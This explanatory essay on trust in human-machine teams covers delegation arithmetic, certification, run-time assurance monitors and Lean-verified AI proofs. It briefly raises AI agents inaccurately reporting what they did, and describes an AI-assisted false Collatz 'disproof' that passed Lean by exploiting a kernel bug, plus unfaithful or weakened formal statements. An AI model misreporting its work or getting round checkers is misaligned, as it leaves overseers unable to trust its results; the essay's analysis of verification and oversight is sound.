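# Trust as a bottleneck in human-machine teams: must people extend trust where technology cannot establish it?

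## What it means to trust a machine teammate

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and an automated system that share a task and depend on each other's work. Examples include a pilot with an autopilot and a programmer with an AI agent that writes code. Engineers and psychologists have asked since the 1970s how far the people in such teams trust the machine. This matters because people tend not to use a machine they distrust, and if they trust it too readily, they may not notice when it fails.

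Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, can take control of an aircraft, choose an airport, talk to air traffic control and land without help from anyone on board. Garmin obtained certification for it in May 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried it, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). In that time, it had one recorded real-world activation.

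That activation came on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically and picked an airport near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (AIN, 2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated, so they could have taken back control. They left the system engaged, the operator told ABC News (2025), and it landed the aircraft safely. Pilots still handle ordinary landings themselves. Garmin designed the system for emergencies, and it is on standby nearly all the time. The reason may be pilots' unease, regulators' caution, or the fact that a fit pilot can land perfectly well.

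The bottleneck claim generalises from cases like this one. Machines can often do more than people are willing or permitted to let them do, so trust limits what human-machine teams achieve more than capability does.

Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) argue in *Trusted Partners*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the US armed forces will get the full speed and precision that AI promises only if soldiers trust the machines. But they also judged most systems based on machine learning too brittle for operations, because such systems did well in stable test environments but could not yet handle new situations reliably. When a system is that brittle, its capability is still the limit, and soldiers are sensible to be reluctant to trust it. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, but whether a system is too brittle still has to be judged case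 by case.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, people use "trust" for how a person feels about a machine, what the person does with it, and what the machine is like. Most research on trust starts from one of two definitions that separate these meanings.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust between people at work as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", expecting the other to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A supervisor may be willing to give a subordinate an important account, but takes no risk until actually handing it over. Mayer and colleagues also separated trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that does not make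 employees more willing to report bad news.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and they allowed the agent to be a machine. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. Lee and See equate it with the capability of the automation, while Mayer and colleagues break it into ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts).

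The two definitions are more compatible than their wording suggests. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) treat the attitude in Lee and See's definition as an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, and the willingness in Mayer and colleagues' definition as the intention a person forms after weighing that estimate against the perceived risk. On this basis, trust is the attitude of being willing to depend on another party when it could let one down. Reliance is acting on a machine's output or letting the machine act, whatever one's attitude toward it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would make trust in the machine well placed.

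Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for a party that people perceive as acting with volition. They point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, reports that philosophers have traditionally viewed machines the same way: we rely on a shelf to hold books, but the shelf has no attitude towards the job. An autopilot is harder to classify because, unlike rain, it selects among actions on a person's behalf, yet it has no reputation that it wants to protect.

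Each of the three can occur without the others. People sometimes rely on what they don't trust. Devitt observes that people accept privacy policies they consider unreasonable because they want the app, even though they know the company may sell their data. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. It is just as common for people to trust something without relying on it. In an example from Wisniewski and colleagues, a driver says he trusts his navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on his usual road. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

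A low rate of use is therefore weak evidence of low trust. Wisniewski and colleagues warn that use measures trust only after researchers have controlled for outside factors such as workload. Autoland's single activation is almost no evidence of pilots' attitudes, because few flights need it. The bottleneck claim also mixes trust with an outside factor in the phrase "willing or permitted", since a regulation can keep a machine switched off even if its operator trusts it.

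### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for relying on a machine too much or too little. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine properly or to make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

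Operators often have good reason for disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace it commonly to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one flight out of 1,000, and a warning system catches every fault but also sounds on 1 per cent of healthy flights. Over 1,000 flights it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarms is responding reasonably to experience, but it will also ignore the real one. Parasuraman and Riley use the term abuse for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator whatever work the machine doesn't do. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse, and in such cases the problem should be taken up with the designers and managers rather than the operator.

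Lee and See argue that trusting a machine beyond its capability leads to misuse and trusting it too little leads to disuse, which is why much of the field looks for ways to calibrate trust to reliability. But people's trust in a machine is only loosely linked to how they use it, and an organisation can decide how much to rely on the machine before any individual considers the question. On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot missile-defence system in Iraq misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough for it to fire seconds later, killing the pilot. Konaev and colleagues quote an investigation that put part of the blame on operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". They also point to an air-defence culture that encouraged overtrust, and to training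 that gave operators too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from missiles.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Mayer and colleagues argued that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what you trust them to do. Specifying this matters more with machines, because some of what people expect of a trusted colleague may not apply to a machine.

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman separated these expectations by experiment. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) describes how they began with 62 words and phrases related to trustworthiness and asked people to place each on a scale between trust that an agent can complete a task and trust that it will not put a person at risk. They expected two clusters and found four: capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. The first version of their questionnaire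 groups "capable" and "reliable" under performance trust and "sincere" and "ethical" under moral trust. The items listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) include "consistent" and "skilled" for performance trust, and "candid" and "has integrity" for moral trust.

In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into unlabelled groups, choosing how many to use, from two to six. A fifth cluster, benevolence, appeared among the moral terms, and Malle and Ullman added it to their second version.

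People may not use all of these distinctions when they judge a particular machine. Ratings on the separate scales correlate highly, often above 0.5, and statistical analysis usually reduces them to two factors. Malle and Ullman suspect that people's concepts of trust may be finer than their judgements. But when they told participants something about an agent's kindness, the benevolence ratings moved more than the rest, which is some evidence that people do judge the dimensions separately. Respondents can also tick "Does Not Fit" for any item, and they do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. Malle and Ullman think the performance scales may be enough for a self-driving car, but that the moral scales may also be needed for a social robot that talks.

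A record of correct results could remedy doubts about whether a machine is capable and reliable, but it is a much poorer guide to sincerity, such as whether an AI agent accurately reports what it did. Devitt suggests avoiding this problem by asking for integrity from the engineers and companies behind a system and only competence from the system itself. That seems right for a compass or an autopilot, but less so for a system whose makers cannot fully follow how it reaches its decisions, because even honest makers can report only what they know.

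### When to delegate and when to check

Performance trust, at least, can be partly described with arithmetic. Suppose a task has a right and a wrong outcome. The machine gets it right with probability *p* and the person with probability *h*. An error causes a loss of *L*, whoever makes it, and handing the task to the machine saves the person effort worth *s*, in the same units as *L*.

If the person does the task, the expected cost is the chance of error times its price, plus the effort: (1 − *h*)*L* + *s*. If the machine does it and nobody checks, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. Delegation is the cheaper course when

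(1 − *p*)*L* < (1 − *h*)*L* + *s*, which rearranges to ***p* > *h* − *s*/*L***.

The machine does not have to be as reliable as the person to get the job. If *L* = 1,000, *h* = 0.99 and *s* = 20, the threshold is 0.97, so a machine with *p* = 0.98 should get the job even though it errs twice as often. If *L* rises to 10,000, the threshold rises to 0.988 and the same machine should not get the job. As errors become more damaging, the saved effort matters less, until the rule is to pick whichever party is more often right. The effort saved can also be negative, as when setting up the automation takes longer than the job.

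People seldom face a bare choice between doing a task and letting it go, because they can look over the result. Let a check cost *k* and catch a share *d* of the machine's errors, and assume that a caught error costs nothing more to put right. The expected cost of delegating with a check is *k* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Compared with delegating unchecked, the check saves (1 − *p*)*dL* and costs *k*, so it pays only when

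***k* < (1 − *p*)*dL***.

With *L* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.98, the machine's errors cost an average of 20 per task. A check that costs 5 and catches half of the errors saves 10, so it is worth making. If it catches only a tenth, it saves 2 and is not worth making. The check breaks even when it catches a quarter of the errors.

| Course of action (*L* = 1,000, *p* = 0.98, *h* = 0.99, *s* = 20, *k* = 5) | Expected cost |
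|---|---|
| Person does the task | 30 |
| Machine does it, unchecked | 20 |
| Machine does it, check catches half of errors | 15 |
| Machine does it, check catches a tenth of errors | 23 |

A good check also lets people delegate more tasks. At *L* = 10,000, expected loss plus effort comes to 200 per task for the unchecked machine and 120 for the person. A check that catches half the machine's errors lowers its total to 105, which makes delegation the better choice. A poor check is worse than none, since it takes effort and may leave everyone believing that someone is monitoring the machine. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as machines improve. At *L* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.995, even the check that catches half of all errors reduces the expected loss by only 2.5 but takes 5 in effort. A person who stops checking a very good machine may be lazy, or may have worked out that checking isn't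 worth the effort.

The rule describes what a person should do given the true values, but people act on the values they believe. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, with 240 participants and 7,200 decisions. For tasks in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, participants either accepted a simulated AI's output or acted on their own. The researchers scripted the AI's outputs, so they knew its accuracy on every task. Participants delegated mainly according to how accurate they believed the AI to be. Confidence in themselves reduced delegation but had a smaller effect, which fits a comparison of *p* with *h* in which people give *p* more weight.

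Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate that probability theory prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task ten points more confident in the AI started the next about three to four points more confident, although the AI's accuracy on grammar did not predict its accuracy on travel. People can also go wrong by misjudging *h*. Wisniewski and colleagues show that a driver who judges a navigation system correctly can still be wrong to follow it if he underrates his own chance of arriving on time without it.

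None of this is controversial when *p* is known. People may disagree about how bad an error would be, but they can see that this is their disagreement. The dispute over trust begins when *p* is unknown. In the example with a threshold of 0.97, two people who agree only that *p* is between 0.98 and 0.999 have no reason to disagree about delegating, because every value in that range favours it. If the evidence is consistent with any value from 0.90 to 0.999, one may delegate and the other refuse without either making an arithmetic error. A single best estimate of *p* would be enough to apply the rule to one decision, but they would have to agree on where the estimate comes from.

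The pilots over Colorado were in this position. No Autoland system had landed an aircraft in service before, so they could not judge it by its record in real emergencies. That record now consists of one success, which a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of achieving. The pilots' only grounds for confidence were Garmin's testing and the regulator's certificate. If they trusted the system more than those justified, they did so without evidence from its use.

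## The case for proving a machine trustworthy before it is used

The pilots over Colorado could not test Autoland themselves, but Garmin and the regulator had done it for them. One view of the trust bottleneck is that this division of labour is right, that engineers should establish that a machine is trustworthy, and that people are wise to withhold trust until they have.

Under the rule for delegation, whether a machine should get a job depends on *p*, its chance of getting the job right, and trusting the machine more does not change *p*. More trust only leads to more accidents when *p* is too low, and people who don't know that *p* is high enough need evidence. Evidence is also easier to share than trust. Pilots who learn to trust an autopilot from experience must each do so separately, while one sound certificate serves all of them and their passengers. Serving the passengers matters because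 misplaced trust often harms people other than those who placed it. In 2003, for example, operators trusted a Patriot system that shot down an F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

### Certifiable trust

The US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), a twenty-year research plan led by the service's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, is an official statement of this view. It expected the largest gains to come from autonomous systems, and judged that engineers already knew how to build far more autonomy than the Air Force was using. It called developing methods for "establishing certifiable trust in autonomous systems" the "single greatest technical barrier" to using more of it in the near to middle term.

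Certification depends on verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification meets the real need. Adaptive systems are hard to verify by testing because they can meet so many situations. A machine with 50 sensors that each report only "on" or "off" can receive 2⁵⁰ combinations of readings, or about 10¹⁵, and a simulator that ran a million tests a second would need 36 years to try them all. With 100 sensors it would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Real sensors report more than two values, and a system that learns also responds to what has happened to it before. Dahm's team concluded that testers could cover only "an insignificantly small fraction" of the possible inputs, and that nobody could use the methods of 2010 to certify such systems for more than fairly trivial uses.

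They treated this as a problem for engineers. In their main findings, they did not ask commanders or pilots to trust machines more, even though they worried that rivals might gain an advantage by fielding uncertified systems. They asked for new methods of verification and validation, which they expected within a decade, and set a test with a target date of 2017. Machines would take over some or all of the decisions in a simulated air operations centre, including battle management and logistics, using realistic, sometimes corrupted data. Testers would compare the machines' decisions with those of human operators.

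Three methods offer proof without a test of every input. Each moves the burden from the complex machine to something that people can examine.

### Run-time assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds as the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

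*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this story to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor switches control to a verified backup when a complex system is about to leave safe limits. The complex system in the F-16 was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

The monitor repeats one short routine many times a second. The primary controller proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state that the command would produce a moment later. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for what happens next in its simplest version, the Simplex filter:

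**command executed = the primary's command, if the predicted state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup's command.**

Everything turns on the safe set. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no driver could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the backup can still rescue the vehicle from there. For a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from a wall, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, that means

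***v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.**

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks ten times a second. The car needs 25 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, the primary controller issues a command to hold speed. That would leave the car 28 metres away at the next check, which is enough, so the monitor allows the command. At 26 metres, the same command would leave only 24, so the monitor rejects it and brakes, and the car stops a metre short of the wall.

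This reasoning does not depend on how the primary controller works. If every command the monitor lets through leads to a state from which the brakes can still stop the car in time, the car cannot hit the wall, however bad the controller is. Engineers can therefore replace the controller with a more complex one without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues describe a robotics laboratory, the Robotarium, that lets outsiders run their own code on its robots over the internet. Its staff run the code behind a filter that prevents collisions instead of trying to verify it, so they don't need to trust the people who wrote it. The standards body ASTM, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers this method, run-time assurance, as an alternative to assurance at the design stage for aircraft functions too complex to verify.

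However, the proof is about a model of the car, and it fails if the model is wrong. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car in the example needs 50 metres to stop. A monitor set for a dry road would still brake at 26 metres, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres per hour. Engineers can set the monitor for the worst road they expect, but then it will also brake at 50 metres on dry days, and passengers will wonder whether the car is faulty. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes the same limit, that a safe switching rule can be only as good as engineers' knowledge of the states from which the backup can recover.

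The method also requires a safe fallback. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit, but there is no obvious equivalent for a machine that advises a surgeon during an operation. The monitor covers only the dangers that somebody has specified. One designed to keep a delivery drone from hitting trees will not stop it taking a parcel to the wrong house. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say the method should supplement some confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. They advise against using it where a simple controller would do, because the monitor adds cost and more parts that can fail.

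### Assurance cases

Somebody must still establish what the proof about the car leaves open, including that the brakes are as good as the formula assumes, that the sensor measures distance correctly, and that the computer finishes each check in time. An assurance case is a document that brings these together. It states a claim about a system in a particular use, then breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. The argument is the part showing why the smaller claims together establish the large one.

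Suppose a company wants to run the car on the roads of its own factory site. The top claim is that the car will not hit a wall there. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor brakes whenever waiting any longer would be too late | Mathematical proof |
| The brakes take off at least 8 metres per second every second | Brake tests |
| The distance sensor is accurate | Sensor trials |
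| Each check finishes within a tenth of a second | Timing measurements |

A reviewer looks for gaps by imagining how the evidence could be true and the claim false. Suppose the engineers ran all the brake tests in July on dry tarmac, but the company means to drive the car all year. All the evidence could be correct and the car could still hit a wall on a wet road in November. Once the reviewer has identified the gap, the company can test on wet tarmac, set the monitor for weaker brakes, or limit the claim to dry days and keep the car in the garage when it rains.

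An assurance case is a more flexible kind of proof than a theorem, because it can combine mathematics with tests and expert judgement, but it is also easier to do badly. No rule of logic forces the author to consider a hazard such as rain, and the author usually works for the organisation that wants approval. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the outset that the aircraft was safe. How far an assurance case can be trusted depends largely on how hard someone has tried to find flaws in it.

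### Output that people can check

Some machines produce results that people can check without knowing anything about the machine. The clearest case is a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language in which an author, human or AI, writes out every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

The more of the machine's errors a check catches, the less *p* matters. If the check catches them all, *p* affects only how long it takes to get a correct answer, even for a machine that is wrong 99 times in 100.

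Two proofs from November 2026 illustrate this. They concern two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the determinant likewise adds some products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is no comparable shortcut for the permanent, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts how Anthropic proved the conjecture and OpenAI followed with a second proof a few hours later. Both companies' AI systems had found that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must eventually outgrow any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow,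 in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in the field so far.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). OpenAI's Lean proof has 440,000 lines. A mathematician who distrusts both companies and doesn't know how their models work can still accept the result, because Lean's kernel has checked every line. Aaronson (2026) observes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this checking certifies the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally require.

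The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it although it was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. It also got past a slightly outdated version of an independent checker, through an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the fault. By October, they were supplying four additional kernels with Lean, one of which came with a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The official kernel checked that proof, so trust in the proof still depends on the official kernel, but a false theorem would now have to get past several programs that different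 people wrote in different ways. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians ran it through the verified kernel, as its creator recalls in Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*.

The harder part is checking that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. Of 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that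 it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

For VP ≠ VNP, somebody must still read the Lean definitions of a permanent and of a calculation's size and confirm that they match Valiant's. This is far less work than reading 73,000 lines of proof, but checking definitions can also take considerable work. Xena cites a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

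Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can translate a written proof into Lean unfaithfully and still get it accepted, so Lean's approval does not show that the written proof is right. But someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a faithful translation of the theorem's statement, not of the written proof.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a different complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not studied them himself. He is right that trust remains, but it has moved from the author to a checker that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun. Xena's author needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores to recheck Anthropic's 13-million-line proof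 of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The method also works for software. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote the widely used compression program zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct. In a lecture, De Moura (2026, *Lean*) stressed that the proof covers every possible input, which Dahm's team had said no amount of testing could do. The theorem, which de Moura showed in a later talk, is that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gibibyte returns the original. Users care about this property most, but it does not ensure that files get smaller, since a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

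### From certified machines to confident operators

By 2017, the target year for the Air Force's demonstration, the problem that Dahm's team had described was still unsolved. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, quoted the passage about the greatest barrier and explained why existing rules did not help. Safety standards implied that critical software must always give the same output for the same input, which ruled out systems that learn. Certifiers also relied on the human pilot to deal with whatever the tests had missed, and that safeguard weakened as the machine took over more of the flying.

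Lyons and colleagues also doubted that even successful verification would be enough. They cited a 2014 US National Research Council report that called verification, validation and certification "necessary but not sufficient" for people to trust adaptive aircraft systems, and they proposed two additions.

The first is transparency. A system should show people its purpose, what it is doing, how it makes decisions, what it has detected around it and how it divides the work with its human partner. The transparency people need depends on their role: a designer needs to trace a behaviour back to the code, while an operator needs to know when it is safe to take over. The second is training in scenarios that grow harder as the operator improves and include failing communications and conflicting goals, so that people learn the machine's limits before they meet them in real use.

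Both should help an operator to estimate *p*, but neither changes it, and a run of training scenarios samples the possible inputs just as thinly as a run of tests. Lyons and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a robot explained or apologised for a navigation error. People's trust did not recover when the robot did this straight after the mistake, but it recovered completely when the robot used the same words just before they had to decide whether to follow it out of a building in a simulated emergency. The robot was equally reliable in both cases. Designers should therefore include transparency in a programme of proof only if what the machine discloses is evidence of how well it works.

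The US Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems 13 years after *Technology Horizons*, according to the US National Academies report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023). The National Academies recommended that testing continue after systems enter service, because both the software and the conditions they operate in will change.

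Civil aviation regulators have begun to develop rules for machine learning. They ordinarily expect a manufacturer to trace each piece of critical software to a written requirement, but a neural network gets its behaviour from data, so no line in it corresponds to a requirement. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks for evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. The applicant first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the altitudes, the weather and the types of runway. It then shows that the training data represent those conditions, and that the finished network performs well on data from the same conditions that were not used in training. The agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work alongside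 them. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, which are much harder to certify because they change after the regulator has examined them.

### Tasks without a specification

Proving a machine trustworthy before it is used requires a specification of what it is supposed to do. Mathematicians can write one for the permanent of a matrix, but nobody can for many of the jobs that people would most like to hand over. A car should stop for pedestrians, but no engineer can define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels. A good summary of a patient's notes leaves out what does not matter, but doctors disagree about what that is. Without a specification, there is nothing to verify the machine against, so a demand for proof before use can never be met.

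Defenders of proof can answer that a machine can be useful without a complete specification. The car's monitor can rule out one kind of crash with just a rule about walls, without defining good driving. Where even a partial rule is missing, the operator can restrict the machine to conditions in which one exists, as when the factory car is kept in on wet days. A company that cannot define a fair response to a customer's complaint can still let an AI agent issue refunds of up to £50 and send everything else to staff, which limits the cost of each mistake.

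This answer is strongest where the harm is physical and sensors can measure how close it is, and weaker where the harm lies in the content of the machine's output. A cap on refunds does not stop an agent from giving customers false information, and a rule against false information is as hard to write as the missing specification. Restricting a machine to known conditions also requires a way to detect when those conditions have ended. A rain sensor is enough for the factory car, but for a system that reads medical scans, recognising an unfamiliar kind of patient may be as hard as reading the scan.

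Defenders of proof accept that this restriction also leaves the machine unused in every situation that nobody has managed to specify. Dahm's team listed the ability to adapt to a changing environment among the key attributes of the autonomy they wanted, and Lyons and colleagues expected autonomous systems to be most valuable where uncertainty is high. Changing and uncertain situations are the hardest to specify.

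## The case for extending trust where proof runs out

If soldiers leave a reconnaissance drone unused because nobody can specify every situation it may meet, they lose the information it would have gathered. Some writers conclude that engineers cannot remove all the uncertainty about how a machine will behave, and that the people who work with it must deal with part of that uncertainty by learning to trust it. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood develops this view most fully in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), using working dogs as his model. He discusses medicine but focuses on war, where soldiers have little time and often nobody to ask.

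### From opacity to familiarity

Wood defines AI as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that adapts on incomplete information will rarely be wholly predictable. Armies always fight with incomplete information, so he expects them to want more and more of this capacity. He also expects the systems to become more opaque, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. He thinks many existing systems may never become transparent.

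Engineers have tried to make up for this with explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output. Wood objects that explanations help only people who already trust them. Suppose a targeting system labels a lorry as hostile and gives as its reason a rocket launcher on the back. If the operator cannot see a launcher, she has to take the explanation on trust, as she would have taken the label. If she can see one, the explanation has given her something to check, so Wood's premise seems too strong for explanations of that kind. He does accept that explanations can help someone who knows the system well, although they may also give a false sense of security.

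His next premise is that people already trust beings whose inner workings they cannot see. Nobody can inspect a colleague's mind, and soldiers have long worked with animals that sometimes disobey. Wood also imagines an opaque weapon that works as intended in every test and holds back when a target is unclear or civilians are near. People could reasonably call it capable, reliable and even ethical, which are three of the four qualities Malle and Ullman found in their work on trust. The example shows that trust does not require transparency, but people would trust this weapon because of its test record, which a defender of proof would also accept as a reason to trust it.

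According to Wood, trust rests mainly on familiarity. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what. Wood thinks they pick up cues they cannot name, so familiarity helps them predict the machine as well as feel at ease with it. He adds in a note that pet owners are not always good at predicting their animals, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary.

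If Wood is right about the cues, familiarity is a kind of evidence. A handler who has watched a system through 500 exercises knows its track record, even if she could not write it down. Philosophers have defended trust that goes further beyond the evidence, but Wood's argument mostly requires people to trust on evidence that only the handler has. Nobody else can examine that evidence, however. A civilian living under the drone's flight path can ask to see a certificate but has no way to check a handler's feel for the machine. Wood hopes that a relationship every pet owner understands would reassure the public, but leaves it to later research to test this.

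### What a handler does

Wood considers two other comparisons that military writers have used. Child soldiers are unpredictable in ways that a usable weapon must not be, and the comparison also raises the wrong of using children as soldiers at all. The centaur, half human and half horse, suits a person and a machine that act as one, but it obscures cases in which the machine does something nobody intended. A combat dog is trained, usually reliable and close to its handler, but it can still act against a command. Wood therefore wants soldiers to see themselves as handlers of AI systems rather than users.

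Handlers should be present while engineers train the system. They should learn what data the engineers use, see what mistakes the system makes and how the engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it themselves. Wood complains that most discussions of human-machine teams begin with a trained system, which is like buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger.

In the field, officers give orders to the handler, who judges whether the law of war permits using the system there. The handler also halts a strike that would put civilians in too much danger. Suppose a handler found during training that a drone mistook tractors under netting for armoured vehicles. If her unit moves into farmland at harvest time, she has a reason to keep the drone from attacking anything she has not looked at herself. Afterwards, handlers help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

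Handlers are also responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is when a dog bites the wrong person. Wood offers this as an answer to "responsibility gaps", in which an autonomous machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. Being responsible gives a handler a strong reason to be careful, but it does not give her control. If the supplier trained the system on corrupted data, she may be held responsible for a fault she had no way of noticing. This is fair only if she also has the access to training and repair that Wood demands, and an army could easily make her responsible without providing that access.

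Wood limits his argument in several ways, most importantly in a footnote assuming that any system an army might deploy already complies with the law of war. Such a system must be reliable and predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects, and using a grossly unpredictable one would be impermissible however well its handler knew it. Someone therefore has to establish a good deal about the machine before a handler starts working with it.

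Wood also worries about soldiers becoming attached to machines. He cites a 2009 news story about a bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully took a broken robot to the repair shop and asked for "Scooby-Doo" to be put back together, and another who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue one. Armies use robots partly to keep soldiers out of such danger. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program that can move between vehicles, so that they can sacrifice a vehicle without losing their partner. He thinks handlers should treat an AI system as a collaborator, though he doubts it can be sincere, as a dog can, and says it is not an agent, at least not yet. He concedes that comparing AI to dogs may itself encourage unwarranted trust. He describes his account as a sketch, and experiments would have to test whether training and familiarity improve people's judgement of AI systems.

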